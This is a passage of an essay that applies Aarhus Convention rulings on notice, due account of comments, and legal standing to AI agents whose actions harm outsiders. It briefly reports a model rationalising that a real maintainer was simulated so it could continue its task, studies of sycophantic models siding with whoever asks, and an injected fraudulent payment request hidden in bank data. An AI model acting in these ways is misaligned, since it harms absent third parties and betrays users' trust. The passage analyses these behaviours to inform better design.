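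The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 people through a paid survey platform that could not select AI practitioners directly, although they screened for experience. The interviewees were volunteers. The results are better evidence of what tends to motivate consultation than of how many companies do it.

Earlier research had similar findings, though. Kallina and colleagues cite a study of practitioners who already favoured public participation but rarely saw it at work, often because of the time and money it took. They also cite a review of 80 academic projects, most of which gave participants no power over the core objectives.

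Better participation would help a developer identify the kinds of people its agents may harm. The maker of Priya's coding agent might learn from hospital staff that small changes to shared code can disrupt medical records. But the maker of the booking agent could not have consulted Ben, because nobody knew when the agent was built that Anna would want to cancel his seat. In the Czech case, the Compliance Committee refused to let an early consultation replace a later one. By the same reasoning, consulting people while an agent is being built should not replace consulting those affected when it acts.

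### Notice at the moment an agent acts

Ben's name is on the booking, so the agent could write to him before it cancels anything. A message that Anna was "reviewing the group's travel arrangements" would be too vague to be useful, like the Lithuanian notice. The agent should tell him that it plans to cancel his seat on Tuesday's flight, who asked for this, when it will happen and how he can object.

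The message also has to reach him. He has no account with the travel company, so he wouldn't see a notification in its app. An email might work, but a warning from an unknown agent that he will lose his seat unless he clicks a link looks a lot like a scam. It may be better for the airline to pass the message on, if he already gets emails from it.

Finally, the message has to reach Ben before the agent makes the cancellation hard to avoid. If the agent has already spent the money from his seat on a non-refundable hotel room for Anna, Ben is in the same position as people consulted after the authority has chosen the site.

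Priya's agent can't write to everyone whose program uses Oskar's library, so it needs something closer to a public notice. A warning on the library's download page would reach many more of them than a post on the parcel company's blog, which almost none of them would see. Better still, the library could show a warning whenever a program used two-digit years.

Careful programmers already mark a feature as due for removal, publish a version in which it still works but warns people who use it, and delete it only in a later version. The clinic would then have time to change its appointment system, and its patients would never need to hear about the problem.

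### Overload, privacy and cost

If agents sent a message about everything they did, people would stop reading the messages. A programmer whose work depends on 300 libraries, each changing twice a month, would get about 20 notices a day and could easily miss the one about two-digit years. Article 6(2) requires notice to be "effective", and a notice that people have learned to ignore is not, so the article gives a reason to send fewer.

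Notifying people can also invade privacy, because the agent may have to search for them and the notice itself may reveal private information. A message to Ben's daughter, for example, would reveal her father's plans, and perhaps he wanted to surprise her. Public notices at least avoid the search, because they don't require a list of names.

Telling the affected person is sometimes dangerous. For example, a woman leaving a violent partner may ask an agent to cancel a trip they booked together. If the agent automatically sent him the details, it could put her at risk, so its operator needs a way to pass such cases to a trained person.

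The effort of informing people is a weaker objection when the affected person is easy to find. The Court's test in *Flausch* is whether the authority could have used a better method without disproportionate effort. An agent can send a message with almost no effort. The main burdens are the delay while it waits for replies, which may lose Anna a cheap fare, and the work of dealing with them.

These objections are reasons to send fewer notices rather than none. One sensible approach is to base notice on how serious the effect is and how easily someone can undo it.

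| Effect on Ben | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Keep a record but send no message, for example when moving him back one row | Tell him afterwards, for example when choosing his meal just before the airline's deadline |
| Serious | Tell him at once and explain how to reverse it, for example when the airline will restore his seat free for 24 hours | Tell him first and wait, for example when cancelling a seat that he could not get back |

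If Ben doesn't reply in the last case, a person should decide what to do. Anna's agent shouldn't treat his silence as consent, since he may not have seen the message.

The Convention supports part of this scheme. The Committee accepts less notice for a forest road than for a nuclear plant. The Convention has no explicit rule about reversibility, but it requires early notice for a similar reason, which is that people need to hear about a decision before it closes off their options. If Ben can easily restore his seat, his options are still open after the agent acts.

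That is only true if Ben finds out in time. A 24-hour refund period is no use to him if he reads the message after three days. The agent should therefore treat an action as reversible only if it can still be undone when Ben is likely to learn of it. The property owners on Ios found out when building work started.

Someone also has to decide which effects are serious. In a case about a nuclear plant in Belarus, the Committee found that public authorities, not the developer, should classify a project as "national" or "local" for public participation. A travel company has an interest in calling cancellations minor. The company should classify common actions before any task starts, as with the test for who is affected. A regulator could then check the list.

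Sorting actions one at a time can still miss small harms that add up. If an agent moves thousands of hotel guests to slightly noisier rooms, no single guest may deserve a warning, but the company should publish how often it happens.

In an emergency, notice may have to wait even if the effect is serious and permanent. Suppose Oskar finds that his software library has a flaw that lets criminals steal passwords, and the only safe fix will break some people's programs. Announcing the change a month ahead would also alert criminals to the flaw. He should publish the fix immediately and then tell the people whose programs it broke.

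## How much the interests of those concerned must weigh

Suppose Ben reads the agent's message on Sunday, two days before the flight, and writes back that he needs his seat. The agent could obey him, weigh his trip against Anna's savings, or file his email and cancel anyway.

Article 6(8) of the Aarhus Convention deals with the same problem for permits by requiring authorities to take "due account" of the outcome of public participation when they decide. The Convention doesn't define the phrase, so the Compliance Committee has had to interpret it through individual complaints.

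### What "due account" requires

The leading case is the one from Murcia, Spain, in which photocopies cost €2.05 a page. The complaint, the Association for Environmental Justice's *Communication on non-compliance by Spain with the Aarhus Convention*, concerned a plan to build on the city's traditional farmland.

According to Schneider and Andrusevych, the Committee held that people who live near a project don't have the final say on whether it goes ahead or what it looks like, and that the authority doesn't always need their acceptance. The authority must seriously consider every comment it receives, but it doesn't have to adopt them all. That would often be impossible, for example when one neighbour wants the access road to the north and another wants it to the south.

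Later findings made this more demanding. One new requirement is that the authority must consider the public's comments itself, since a company that wants a permit is a poor judge of the objections to it. In Belarus, the developer and its consultant had to record each comment and explain why they accepted or rejected it, but the officials who made the decision had no such duty. In Lithuania, the developer's consultant drafted both the replies to the public and the evaluation of their comments. The Committee accepted neither arrangement.

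The authority also may not rank comments by who sent them. In a Czech case, the Committee wrote that a system in which some people's comments "count less" would be inconsistent with the Convention. The authority can presumably still say that some comments are more persuasive than others. For example, a neighbour's test results from her well are better evidence than a statement that clean water is important.

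Finally, the authority must explain how it took the public's comments into account. One Lithuanian decision gave the dates of the hearings and a reference to the minutes, which was not enough. Private replies to each person who commented were not enough either, because the reasons have to be public. In a Polish case, the Committee accepted that officials may group comments in a table, but for each comment they must explain what they accepted and how the decision reflects it, and what they rejected and why. In a Bulgarian case, officials held six hearings on a change to a spatial plan and summarised everything people had said in eight lines, and the Committee found a breach.

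### What a duty to give reasons can and cannot secure

Suppose a woman writes that fuel from a proposed refinery could leak into her well, which lies downhill from the storage tanks. If the authority has to answer her in public, somebody has to read her letter, and an official who had overlooked the well will learn about it. If the official replies that the well is uphill, she can send a map showing that it isn't. Giving reasons can in this way help to produce better decisions, which the Convention's preamble, reprinted by Andrusevych and Kern, lists among the aims of participation.

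But the authority could also reply that it has considered the risk to her well and accepts it because the region needs fuel. That reason may well satisfy Article 6(8), even if most people would have decided differently, because the requirement to take "due account" doesn't specify how to weigh wells against fuel. If the well deserves firmer protection, it has to come from another law, such as a limit on groundwater pollution.

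Giving reasons also does little good when the decision-maker has no real choice left. The Dutch government agreed with the provinces to increase a target before it consulted the public on the draft plan containing that target. The Committee concluded that the agreement had removed any realistic option of rejecting the increase. In the Danube canal case, the timetable was too short for officials to take comments into account meaningfully.

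Written reasons from an AI system are weaker evidence that it considered the objections. An official who has written careful answers to 500 letters has probably read the letters, but a language model can write 500 polite and specific answers in minutes, whether or not any objection affected what it did. Mythos 5, for example, wrote many arguments for treating a real maintainer as simulated, all of which let it carry on with its task.

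However, a developer can test an agent in a way that nobody can test an official, by repeating the same decision with a different objection. Ben might write in some runs that he would quite like to go, and in others that he is flying out to donate a kidney to his daughter. If the agent cancels his seat just as often in both cases, it isn't weighing what he says, however thoughtful its replies are.

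### How developers tell models to weigh outsiders

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It distinguishes principals, whose instructions the model should give weight to, from other people whose interests it should give weight to. Anthropic calls this second group "non-principals", and Ben is one of them.

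Anthropic wants the model to keep caring about the wellbeing of non-principals. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. If an email contains instructions, the model should treat them as information, not commands. Ben's "please don't cancel my seat" therefore doesn't bind the agent, but the agent should take his objection into account. The Committee took a fairly similar position in the Murcia case.

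Anthropic also lists what should affect the weight of a possible harm. The last column of this table applies its factors to Ben.

| Factor | What the model should consider | Ben's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Almost certain |
| Counterfactual impact | Whether the model's action makes a difference | Some, though Anna could cancel the seat herself |
| Severity | How bad the harm is, and whether anyone can reverse it | Moderate, and hard to reverse if the flight is full |
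| Breadth | How many people it reaches | Ben and his daughter |
| Causal closeness | Whether the model causes the harm directly or helps someone else to | Direct |
| Consent | Whether the person agreed | No, he objected |
| Responsibility | Whether, for instance, someone deceived the model | Lower if Anna falsely said that Ben had agreed |
| Vulnerability | Whether the people involved are easy to hurt | Low, as far as the agent knows |

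What Anna asked for also matters. Anthropic generally holds a model to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows an instruction. Anthropic compares a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted with one who does so because the client insisted. If Anna asked only for a cheaper trip, and cancelling Ben's seat was the agent's idea, the agent needs a better justification than if she had told it to cancel the seat.

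Anthropic gives the factors no numerical weights, and it describes the overall balance in three ways that can give different answers. When the interests of users and third parties conflict, the model should do what is "most beneficial". In the same sentence, Anthropic compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes. Elsewhere, it wants the model to avoid being responsible for actions whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits.

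Suppose cancelling the seat saves Anna €200 and costs Ben the equivalent of €210. An agent that does whatever is most beneficial will not cancel it. An agent that holds back only when the harm clearly outweighs the benefit may cancel it, since €10 is a small difference. For an agent that behaves like the contractor, neither figure matters much, because it decides based on whether a rule protects other people's bookings. If Ben stood to lose €2,000, the first two agents would both leave the seat alone.

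Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It accepts that rules are more predictable and that people can more easily see when a model has broken one. Predictability matters more to Ben than to Anna, because she can correct the agent or stop using it if its judgement surprises her, and he can't.

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a model should obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a specific category that requires it to refuse or give a safer answer. OpenAI acknowledges that empowering the user conflicts directly with preventing harm when an instruction is harmful. Its examples, instructions for self-harm and advice that helps someone carry out a violent act, are far more serious than cancelling a colleague's flight.

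OpenAI's approach to side effects may help Ben more. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that an agent filling in the details of a task should carefully control its effects on the real world. If Anna asked only for savings, Ben's lost seat is a side effect, and the agent has a reason to avoid it. But if she told the agent to cancel his seat, she asked for that loss, and it is much less clear that a rule about side effects applies. For harms of this size, both companies seem to give Ben more protection when an agent is careless than when Anna is determined to cause the harm.

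Neither approach gives Ben an explanation of how his objection affected the result, although the Committee required such an explanation in the Polish case. Anthropic doesn't require a model to explain even to its user why it declined a task.

### Loyalty to the user

Other proposals would tie AI systems more closely to their users. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents should meet the standard of a *fiduciary*, someone who must act in another person's best interests, as a lawyer must for a client. The agent would also have to disclose conflicts of interest and protect private information. For example, a platform that had taken money from payday lenders would have to disclose this to a user who asked about business loans. Erickson accepts that the duty could fall on the companies behind the agents instead.

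Loyalty of this kind is mainly a rule against betraying the user, so it is less bad for Ben than it sounds. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a hypothetical shopping agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and buys the more expensive one because its company has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did that would break the duty of loyalty. The duty forbids the company to profit at Anna's expense, which doesn't imply that she may profit at Ben's expense.

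The law also limits what an agent may do for its principal. As Riedl and Desai put it, the principal's authority never supersedes the law. People also can't normally authorise an agent to do what they have no right to do themselves. So if Ben paid for his own seat, an agent that refuses to cancel it isn't being disloyal to its principal.

If Anna paid for the seat, the law may leave the agent free to cancel it. Erickson would let a fiduciary agent refuse acts that are illegal or highly unethical, and thinks it may matter whether a harm falls on the user or on other people, but says little about those other people. Riedl and Desai find that the law of agency considers third parties but computer science has neglected them. However, their examples are people who do business with the agent and need to know whom it represents, and Ben isn't doing business with it.

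Human fiduciaries usually work in settings that protect the other side. A lawyer can press a client's case hard because the opponent also has a lawyer and a judge decides between them. Ben has no lawyer, agent or judge to protect him. One-sided loyalty is much harder to justify when the other person is absent, so an AI agent should probably take more care of Ben's interests.

Loyalty to the user conflicts most directly with notifying third parties. Erickson's fiduciary agent would not share a user's information with third parties without explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. Warning Ben would reveal Anna's plan, so the agent would need her permission. If she refuses, it can keep her secret and decline to cancel the seat until she lets it tell him. She can still cancel it herself.

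The agent can often help outsiders without being disloyal to its user. Cancelling Ben's seat, moving Chloe's flight and changing Dev's hotel would each save Anna the same amount, so the agent can choose the option that hurts least, which is unlikely to be cancelling Ben's trip. If sparing everyone would cost Anna an extra €5, the agent can tell her so and let her decide, since she may not have realised that anyone would lose out.

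### Whether models take the user's side

Even an agent with good instructions about outsiders may hear only one side. Anna can tell it that Ben has been unreliable, or that he said he didn't mind, and Ben isn't there to disagree. The problem is worse if the model is *sycophantic*, meaning that it tends to agree with users and flatter them.

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist, and her colleagues tested this on 11 models in *ELEPHANT* (2025). Some of their material came from an online forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge who was in the wrong. In one test, they gave the models each side's account of the same conflict. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. This is good evidence of bias towards the user, because only the person asking changed.

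A second paper by Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 models endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than humans did, including when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict of their own. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the sycophantic answers as better, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings may make the problem worse.

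These results concern advice rather than action, and the models are more than a year old. Newer ones may be less sycophantic, or may only flatter people less obviously. Researchers could fairly easily repeat the two-sided test on current agents by giving one agent Anna's account and another Ben's, and checking whether each agent gives the seat to whoever is asking.

More recent work looks more narrowly at whether models rely on claims they can't check. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 conversations in which a user makes such a claim, each with two possible helpful replies, only one of which relied on the claim. They used 1,800 to learn an adjustment to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and kept 200 for testing. In all six open models they tried, from the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families, turning the adjustment up or down made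 the replies more or less trusting.

An agent can be less trusting in this sense without refusing the request. If Anna says that Ben has agreed to stay at home, the agent could prepare the cancellation and hold it until Ben confirms.

Turning down trust might not help Ben overall, though. In their tests of agents, Lasnier and colleagues applied the adjustment to everything the agent read, including tool results as well as user messages. In one example, a less trusting agent ignored a fraudulent request for money hidden in a list of bank transactions. But an email from Ben would also reach the agent through a tool, so the same adjustment might make it doubt him too. The experiments don't show whether a model can learn to question Anna's account while still weighing Ben's fairly.

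### Thirty seconds, ten million times

So far the harm has been large enough for someone to notice. But suppose an assistant sends one unwanted message to a stranger on behalf of each of its users, perhaps to ask for a restaurant recommendation, and each message takes 30 seconds to read and delete. With ten million users, strangers would lose 300 million seconds, or about 83,000 hours. That is about 46 years of work at 1,800 hours a year.

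The total can't be judged on its own, because the benefits add up too, and multiplying both sides by ten million doesn't change which is bigger. If each message saves its user a minute, users gain about 167,000 hours, twice what the strangers lose. If each saves only 20 seconds, users gain about 56,000 hours, and everyone together is about 28,000 hours worse off.

Another problem with judging each message alone is that small net losses get rounded down to zero. A loss of 30 seconds doesn't clearly outweigh a gain of 20, so an agent that holds back only for clear harms will send the message every time. An error of ten seconds is trivial once, but the agent makes the same error ten million times, and the losses add up.

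Prevention also looks like too much work when each message is judged separately. Suppose an engineer needs 200 hours to build a filter that stops the most pointless 1% of the messages. Spending 200 hours to save one stranger 30 seconds would be absurd, but the filter saves strangers 833 hours in total.

The messages may also go to the same person. If 1,000 agents each take half a minute of Oskar's time on the same day with a quick question about his date library, he loses more than eight hours, a whole working day.

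Environmental law has had to address projects that are harmless individually but harmful together. Ireland used to exempt peat extraction below a certain area from environmental assessment, and no peat project had ever required an assessment, even though the country kept losing valuable bogs. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland because such size limits ignored the cumulative effect of many small projects.

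Anthropic similarly describes a model's choices in conversations as more like policies than individual decisions, because many people send similar requests. It suggests that the model imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Some tasks may be so dangerous that the model should decline them even if only one user in a million would use the result to hurt someone.

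That exercise is about users who want different things, and Anthropic applies it mainly to misuse. It would need to be extended slightly to cover the strangers, by having the agent ask what would happen if every similar agent sent this message. Otherwise the harm looks as narrow as possible, since each message reaches one person. The agent may not know how many others are doing the same thing, but the company that runs the service does, so the company should add up the harm when it decides what its agents may send.

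### Adding up small harms

Some philosophers would object to adding these losses together. The total is 83,000 hours, but each of the ten million strangers loses only half a minute, and it isn't obvious that their losses combine into something that anyone has a serious reason to complain about.

T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An accident in the transmitter room of a television station leaves Jones receiving extremely painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. To rescue him, the station would have to interrupt the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. If we added up the viewers' disappointment, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there.

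The objection is persuasive when something serious is at stake for someone else. Suppose the assistant's messages ask strangers to consider donating a kidney, and one message in 100 million finds a donor who saves a patient's life. At half a minute per message, strangers would lose about 833,000 hours for each life saved, or 95 years, which is longer than the patient is likely to live. Someone who counts every lost hour equally would stop the messages. Scanlon's example suggests that the assistant should send them, because half a minute is trivial compared with a life.

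It has much less force against the restaurant messages. Both the strangers and the users have only seconds at stake, so nobody is in Jones's position. Many people who deny that trivial losses can add up to outweigh a severe one accept adding them when everything at stake is trivial. Without some adding, it is hard to explain why a company should fix a small nuisance that affects millions of people. Baum's problem of aggregation applies here too, because whoever designs the system has to choose how to add the losses.

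Oskar's case is easier, because all the lost time is his. Even someone who refuses to add up losses across people can add up Oskar's lost half minutes. Derek Parfit made a related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a story about a thousand torturers. Each presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by too little to notice, but together they leave every victim in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other people's acts, even if it makes no noticeable difference alone.

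A company could therefore start with limits that don't depend on settling the dispute. It could cap how many messages its agents send to any one person, and let people refuse them all with a single reply. The cap would have to cover all its users' agents together, because a limit of one message per agent would still let 1,000 agents take up Oskar's day.

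## What a person must show to challenge a decision

Suppose the authority reads the letter from the woman who fears for her well, replies that the region needs fuel, and grants the refinery its permit. She thinks the permit breaks the law on groundwater. A court could cancel it, but will consider her groundwater claim only if it first decides that she has standing.

Under Article 9 of the Aarhus Convention, a person who asks an authority for emissions figures and is refused can challenge the refusal simply because she made the request. To challenge the permit itself, she may have to show much more.

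### Challenging a permit

Article 9(2) covers permits and other decisions to which the participation rules in Article 6 apply. It entitles the public concerned to challenge them before a court or another independent body, which must be able to review both procedure and substance. Countries may require a challenger to show either a "sufficient interest" or the "impairment of a right". National law defines these terms, but the definitions must fit the aim of giving the public concerned wide access to justice.

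French courts require a claimant to show an interest, while German courts require an impaired right. German courts traditionally ask whether the rule that the authority broke is meant to protect people like the claimant as individuals. A neighbour can rely on a dust limit because it protects the people next door, but no individual can rely on a rule that protects a rare frog, because that rule is for everyone's benefit.

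Writing for the European Environmental Bureau, Martins (2025) draws on nearly a hundred French and German court decisions and points out that environmental law mostly protects nature and the general public. A test based on individual rights therefore excludes much of that law. Martins also finds that French courts presume accredited associations have standing, while individuals have much more difficulty establishing it.

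The farmer with a right to draw water from the river and the swimmer who only enjoys it have the same status while the authority is deciding, but may not once it has decided. The farmer can probably sue whether the country requires a right or only an interest, but the swimmer's chances are much better where an interest is enough.

The EU's Court of Justice has accepted this difference up to a point. In 2015 it let Germany limit individuals to arguments about their own rights. But in *Gruber*, decided the same year, it held that neighbours who belong to the public concerned must be able to contest a decision that a project needs no environmental assessment. Karoline Gruber had objected to a retail park next to her property. The authority had decided that the project needed no assessment, and Austrian law gave neighbours no way to contest that decision.

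### Challenging other breaches of environmental law

Article 9(3) is broader. It applies to members of the public, whether or not a decision concerns them, and covers any act or omission by a public authority or private person that breaks national environmental law. If the refinery emits more than its permit allows, a neighbour may be able to take action against both the company and the authority that failed to stop it.

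In return, countries may offer an administrative procedure instead of a court, and they need to admit only people who "meet the criteria, if any, laid down in its national law".

The leading case on how strict those criteria may be is a 2005 complaint by Bond Beter Leefmilieu, a Flemish federation of environmental groups, about the Council of State, Belgium's highest administrative court. The court required challengers to show a direct and personal interest, which an organisation that defends the environment for everyone can hardly do.

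The Compliance Committee replied that countries don't have to create an *actio popularis*, under which anyone may challenge any decision about the environment. But countries may not set criteria so strict that they "effectively bar all or almost all environmental organizations" from challenging breaches of the law. According to *Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations*, the Committee also reads Article 9(3) as presuming that access should be refused only in exceptional cases.

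The Committee did not find Belgium in breach because the rulings it examined predated the Convention's entry into force there. It warned that Belgium would be in breach if its court kept ruling the same way.

The Belgian test gives countries wide discretion between admitting everyone and admitting almost nobody. Although it mentions only organisations, the Committee later rejected the idea that a country could turn away every individual, advising the EU that a review procedure open only to organisations was not enough.

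Some countries fail even this undemanding test. The Committee found that nobody in Bulgaria could challenge a town's air quality plan, even if the plan broke national law. The Council of the EU's *Draft position paper of the EU and its Member States* contains the draft decision endorsing that finding.

### What an outsider can still claim

In 2021 the Court of Justice decided *Stichting Varkens in Nood*, which shows how Article 9(3) can help someone whom Article 9(2) excludes. A Dutch municipality had approved new housing for 855 sows. A vet who lived about 20 kilometres away challenged the permit, as did three animal welfare and countryside groups. The Dutch court thought she lived too far away for the project to affect her.

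The Netherlands used to let anyone challenge an environmental permit, but it abolished that right in 2005. It still let anyone comment on an application. The vet could therefore take part in the procedure, but she could not go to court if the authority mishandled her participation.

The Court of Justice held that she could rely on Article 9(3) but not on Article 9(2), which protects only the public concerned. Under Article 9(3), if national law gives outsiders a right to participate, they must be able to go to court to defend that right. A country may require them to have commented first, unless they had a good excuse. It may not impose that condition on environmental organisations that belong to the public concerned and sue under Article 9(2).

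An outsider like Karl, who simply objects to refineries, has only a narrow claim. Under a system like the Dutch one, he could complain that the authority threw away his letter, but the ruling doesn't entitle him to argue that the refinery will pollute the water.

### Remedies worth having

Under Article 9(4), all these procedures must provide "adequate and effective remedies", including an order to stop work where appropriate, and must be fair, equitable, timely and not prohibitively expensive.

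An order to stop work matters because a court can take years, and a refinery is hard to undo once it is running. Bulgaria let people ask for such an order, but its courts made the remedy useless by relying on the conclusions of the environmental assessment those people were challenging. If the assessment was wrong about the damage, the judges repeated the mistake. Under the draft decision, Bulgarian courts must assess the risk themselves.

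Legal costs can stop people who have standing from bringing a case. Bulgaria charged non-governmental organisations more than five times as much for a final appeal as it charged sole traders and public authorities, which the Committee found unfair. In *Edwards* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the cost of an environmental case must not exceed the claimant's means or appear objectively unreasonable. In England and Wales, an individual who loses such a case normally has to pay no more than £5,000 towards the other side's costs, but this cap does not cover their own lawyer's fees.

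### When harm to everyone is harm to no one in particular

The EU's own courts apply a much stricter test to people who want to challenge EU measures directly. The test comes from a 1963 case brought by Plaumann, a German company that imported clementines. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had refused to let Germany lower the customs duty on the fruit, and Plaumann wanted to challenge that decision. The treaty required the company to show that the decision was of "individual concern" to it.

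The Court held that a measure addressed to someone else concerns you individually only if it affects you because of attributes peculiar to you or circumstances that set you apart from everyone else. Plaumann's challenge failed because anyone could start importing clementines.

This requirement is merely strict when applied to a customs duty, but it is perverse when applied to pollution, because the more people a measure harms, the harder it is for any of them to show that it singles them out. One identifiable farmer poisoned by an EU measure might have standing, but probably nobody would if the measure poisoned a whole continent.

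Companies that a measure regulates can get a court to hear their challenge more easily than third parties can. When the Commission restricted three pesticides to protect bees, the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta challenged the restrictions in the General Court, the lower of the two main EU courts. The court heard their cases and rejected them on the merits in 2018. A beekeeper who wanted to challenge the approval of a pesticide would have had trouble getting the court to consider the merits.

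*Carvalho* applied the rule to climate change. Armando Carvalho, a Portuguese forest owner, had lost his trees in the 2017 fires. He joined other families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji, and an association of young Sami people, to challenge the EU's target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. They wanted a cut of 50% to 60%.

The families argued that climate change harms each person differently, since one family loses a forest and another loses its grazing. In 2019 the General Court accepted that climate change is likely to affect everyone in some way and that the effects differ, but held that this was not enough for standing. The families also complained that the test gives people less protection the more widespread the harm is. The Court of Justice dismissed their appeal in 2021, holding that judges may not interpret the treaty's condition so generously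 that it no longer has any effect.

The Court's reading of "individual concern" is defensible, since the words must exclude somebody. But the treaty doesn't define the phrase, and the Court chose this definition when deciding a trade dispute in 1963. In 2025 one of its advisers, Advocate General Emiliou, urged it to loosen the test and to treat applicants equally whether or not their interests are economic.

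The Court defends its standing rule mainly on the ground that people can sue in a national court, which can then ask the Court whether an EU measure is valid. The Commission calls this an essential channel but has acknowledged that national courts very rarely ask such questions. The defence also depends on people being able to bring cases in national courts. The Court has told those courts to hear cases from environmental organisations, using principles that it does not apply to its own standing rule. Another Advocate General, Michal Bobek, argued that the Court should hold itself to the same principles.

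### The American test

In the United States, a person's harm must be her own, but it doesn't have to be unusual. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A claimant must show three things:

- an injury that is concrete, personal to her, and either actual or imminent
- a link between the injury and the conduct she is challenging
- a likelihood that a judgment in her favour would put the injury right

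Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife concerned a rule that exempted American-funded projects abroad from a duty to protect endangered species. Two members of the group had travelled to see such animals, one to Egypt and one to Sri Lanka. Both said they meant to go back, but neither could say when. The Supreme Court held that an intention to return "some day" did not show an imminent injury.

Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, admitted that it might seem trivial to make the women buy plane tickets. Justice Blackmun's dissent called the requirement an empty formality, and he has a point, because buying a ticket doesn't make anyone care more about elephants. But the requirement at least excludes people who disapprove of losing the animals but wouldn't miss them.

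Jonas, who watches birds at the estuary several times a year, would probably have standing to challenge the decision. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the US Supreme Court recognised the standing of people who had stopped using a river because they reasonably feared the mercury in it. They didn't need a legal right to the river, and it didn't matter that their neighbours could have made the same claim.

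*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) concerned harm that everyone shares. The Environmental Protection Agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued that these gases do such widespread harm that nobody could have standing to sue, a result close to that of the *Plaumann* test. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that Massachusetts was losing coastal land it owned to the sea, and that the state's interest was no smaller because others faced similar risks.

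An ordinary homeowner can't rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA* as confidently as a state can, because the majority gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" as a state. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought that a harm to humanity at large was not personal to anyone. People who do show a personal injury can still lose. In *Juliana v. United States*, a federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that climate change had injured some of the young people who were suing, but dismissed their case because it thought no court could order the remedy they wanted.

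The table compares the tests for a decision that would pollute the estuary and the river. The answers are probable rather than certain because national courts differ.

| Claimant | Sufficient interest | Impairment of a right | *Plaumann* | *Lujan* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer with a right to the river's water | Yes | Yes | No, if many others are in the same position | Yes |
| Jonas, who regularly watches the birds | Yes, in a generous system | No | No | Yes |
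| Karl, who objects to all refineries | No | No | No | No |

### The complaint against the EU

In December 2008 the environmental lawyers at ClientEarth complained to the Compliance Committee that the EU's rules broke Article 9. The complaint concerned both the *Plaumann* test and internal review, a procedure the EU had created in 2006 to carry out the Convention. Internal review allowed an environmental organisation to ask an EU institution to reconsider one of its own measures.

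Individuals could not use the review procedure, and it covered only measures "of individual scope", meaning those that address or single out a particular person. It covered a decision to let one company sell a genetically modified maize, but not a measure extending the EU-wide approval of the weedkiller glyphosate. People who could not go to court because a measure affected too many others could not ask for a review either, for much the same reason.

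*Balancing EU Autonomy and International Obligations* reports that organisations sent the Commission 48 requests before the rules changed. The Commission found about 80% of the requests it received between June 2007 and December 2020 wholly or partly inadmissible, in more than half of those cases because the measure was not of individual scope. It found nine requests admissible but rejected those too, usually with a brief statement of why it disagreed.

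The Committee took more than eight years to finish the case. In 2011 it concluded that under the *Plaumann* test, in effect, no member of the public could ever challenge an EU measure on environmental or health grounds. It warned that the EU would be in breach if its courts kept applying the test, unless adequate administrative review made up for it. The courts kept applying it, and in 2015 the Court of Justice overturned General Court rulings that would have opened up internal review. In March 2017 the Committee found the EU in breach of Articles 9(3) and 9(4).

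The Commission replied that it could not tell judges how to read a treaty, so the reform would have to come through legislation. That was a fair answer, but the Commission did not propose legislation until October 2020. Its proposal would have exempted measures that needed further steps to carry them out. The Committee criticised this exemption, and the EU dropped it from the final law, adopted in October 2021. The Meeting of the Parties endorsed the old findings the same month.

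| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Measures open to review | Those of individual scope, adopted under environmental law | Also those of general scope, and those adopted for other purposes, if they may break environmental law |
| Who may ask | Environmental organisations | Also individuals, on strict conditions |
| Who reviews | The institution that adopted the measure | The same institution |
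| What the EU courts then examine | The institution's reply | The institution's reply |

Individuals have been able to ask for a review in two ways since 29 April 2023. A person can show that the measure impairs her rights and affects her more directly than the public at large, for example by threatening her health. Or a group can show a sufficient public interest and gather at least 4,000 supporters from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. Either way, an environmental organisation or a lawyer must represent them, as the European Commission explains on its page for applicants.

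Suppose a Commission measure endangers a lake with 3,000 people living around it, all in Slovenia. Even if they all sign, they need 1,000 more supporters, including 250 in each of four other countries. Large numbers help applicants on this route, whereas they are an obstacle under *Plaumann*. But the route suits a campaign with members across Europe better than a village concerned only with its own lake. By October 2025 no individuals had asked the Commission for a review by either route.

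The reform would not have helped the *Carvalho* families. Parliament and the Council had set the emissions target in legislation, and internal review still covers only non-legislative measures. The Convention allows that exclusion because its definition of a public authority leaves out bodies acting as legislators.

The remedy is also weak. An institution that has just adopted a measure seldom wants to admit that the measure was unlawful. If the applicant then goes to the EU courts, the courts can annul the institution's reply but not the measure, which stays in force throughout. Martins reported in August 2025 that the Commission had never amended, suspended or withdrawn a measure after an internal review. More people can now request a review, but given that record it is hard to call the remedy "effective".

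### Public money for power stations

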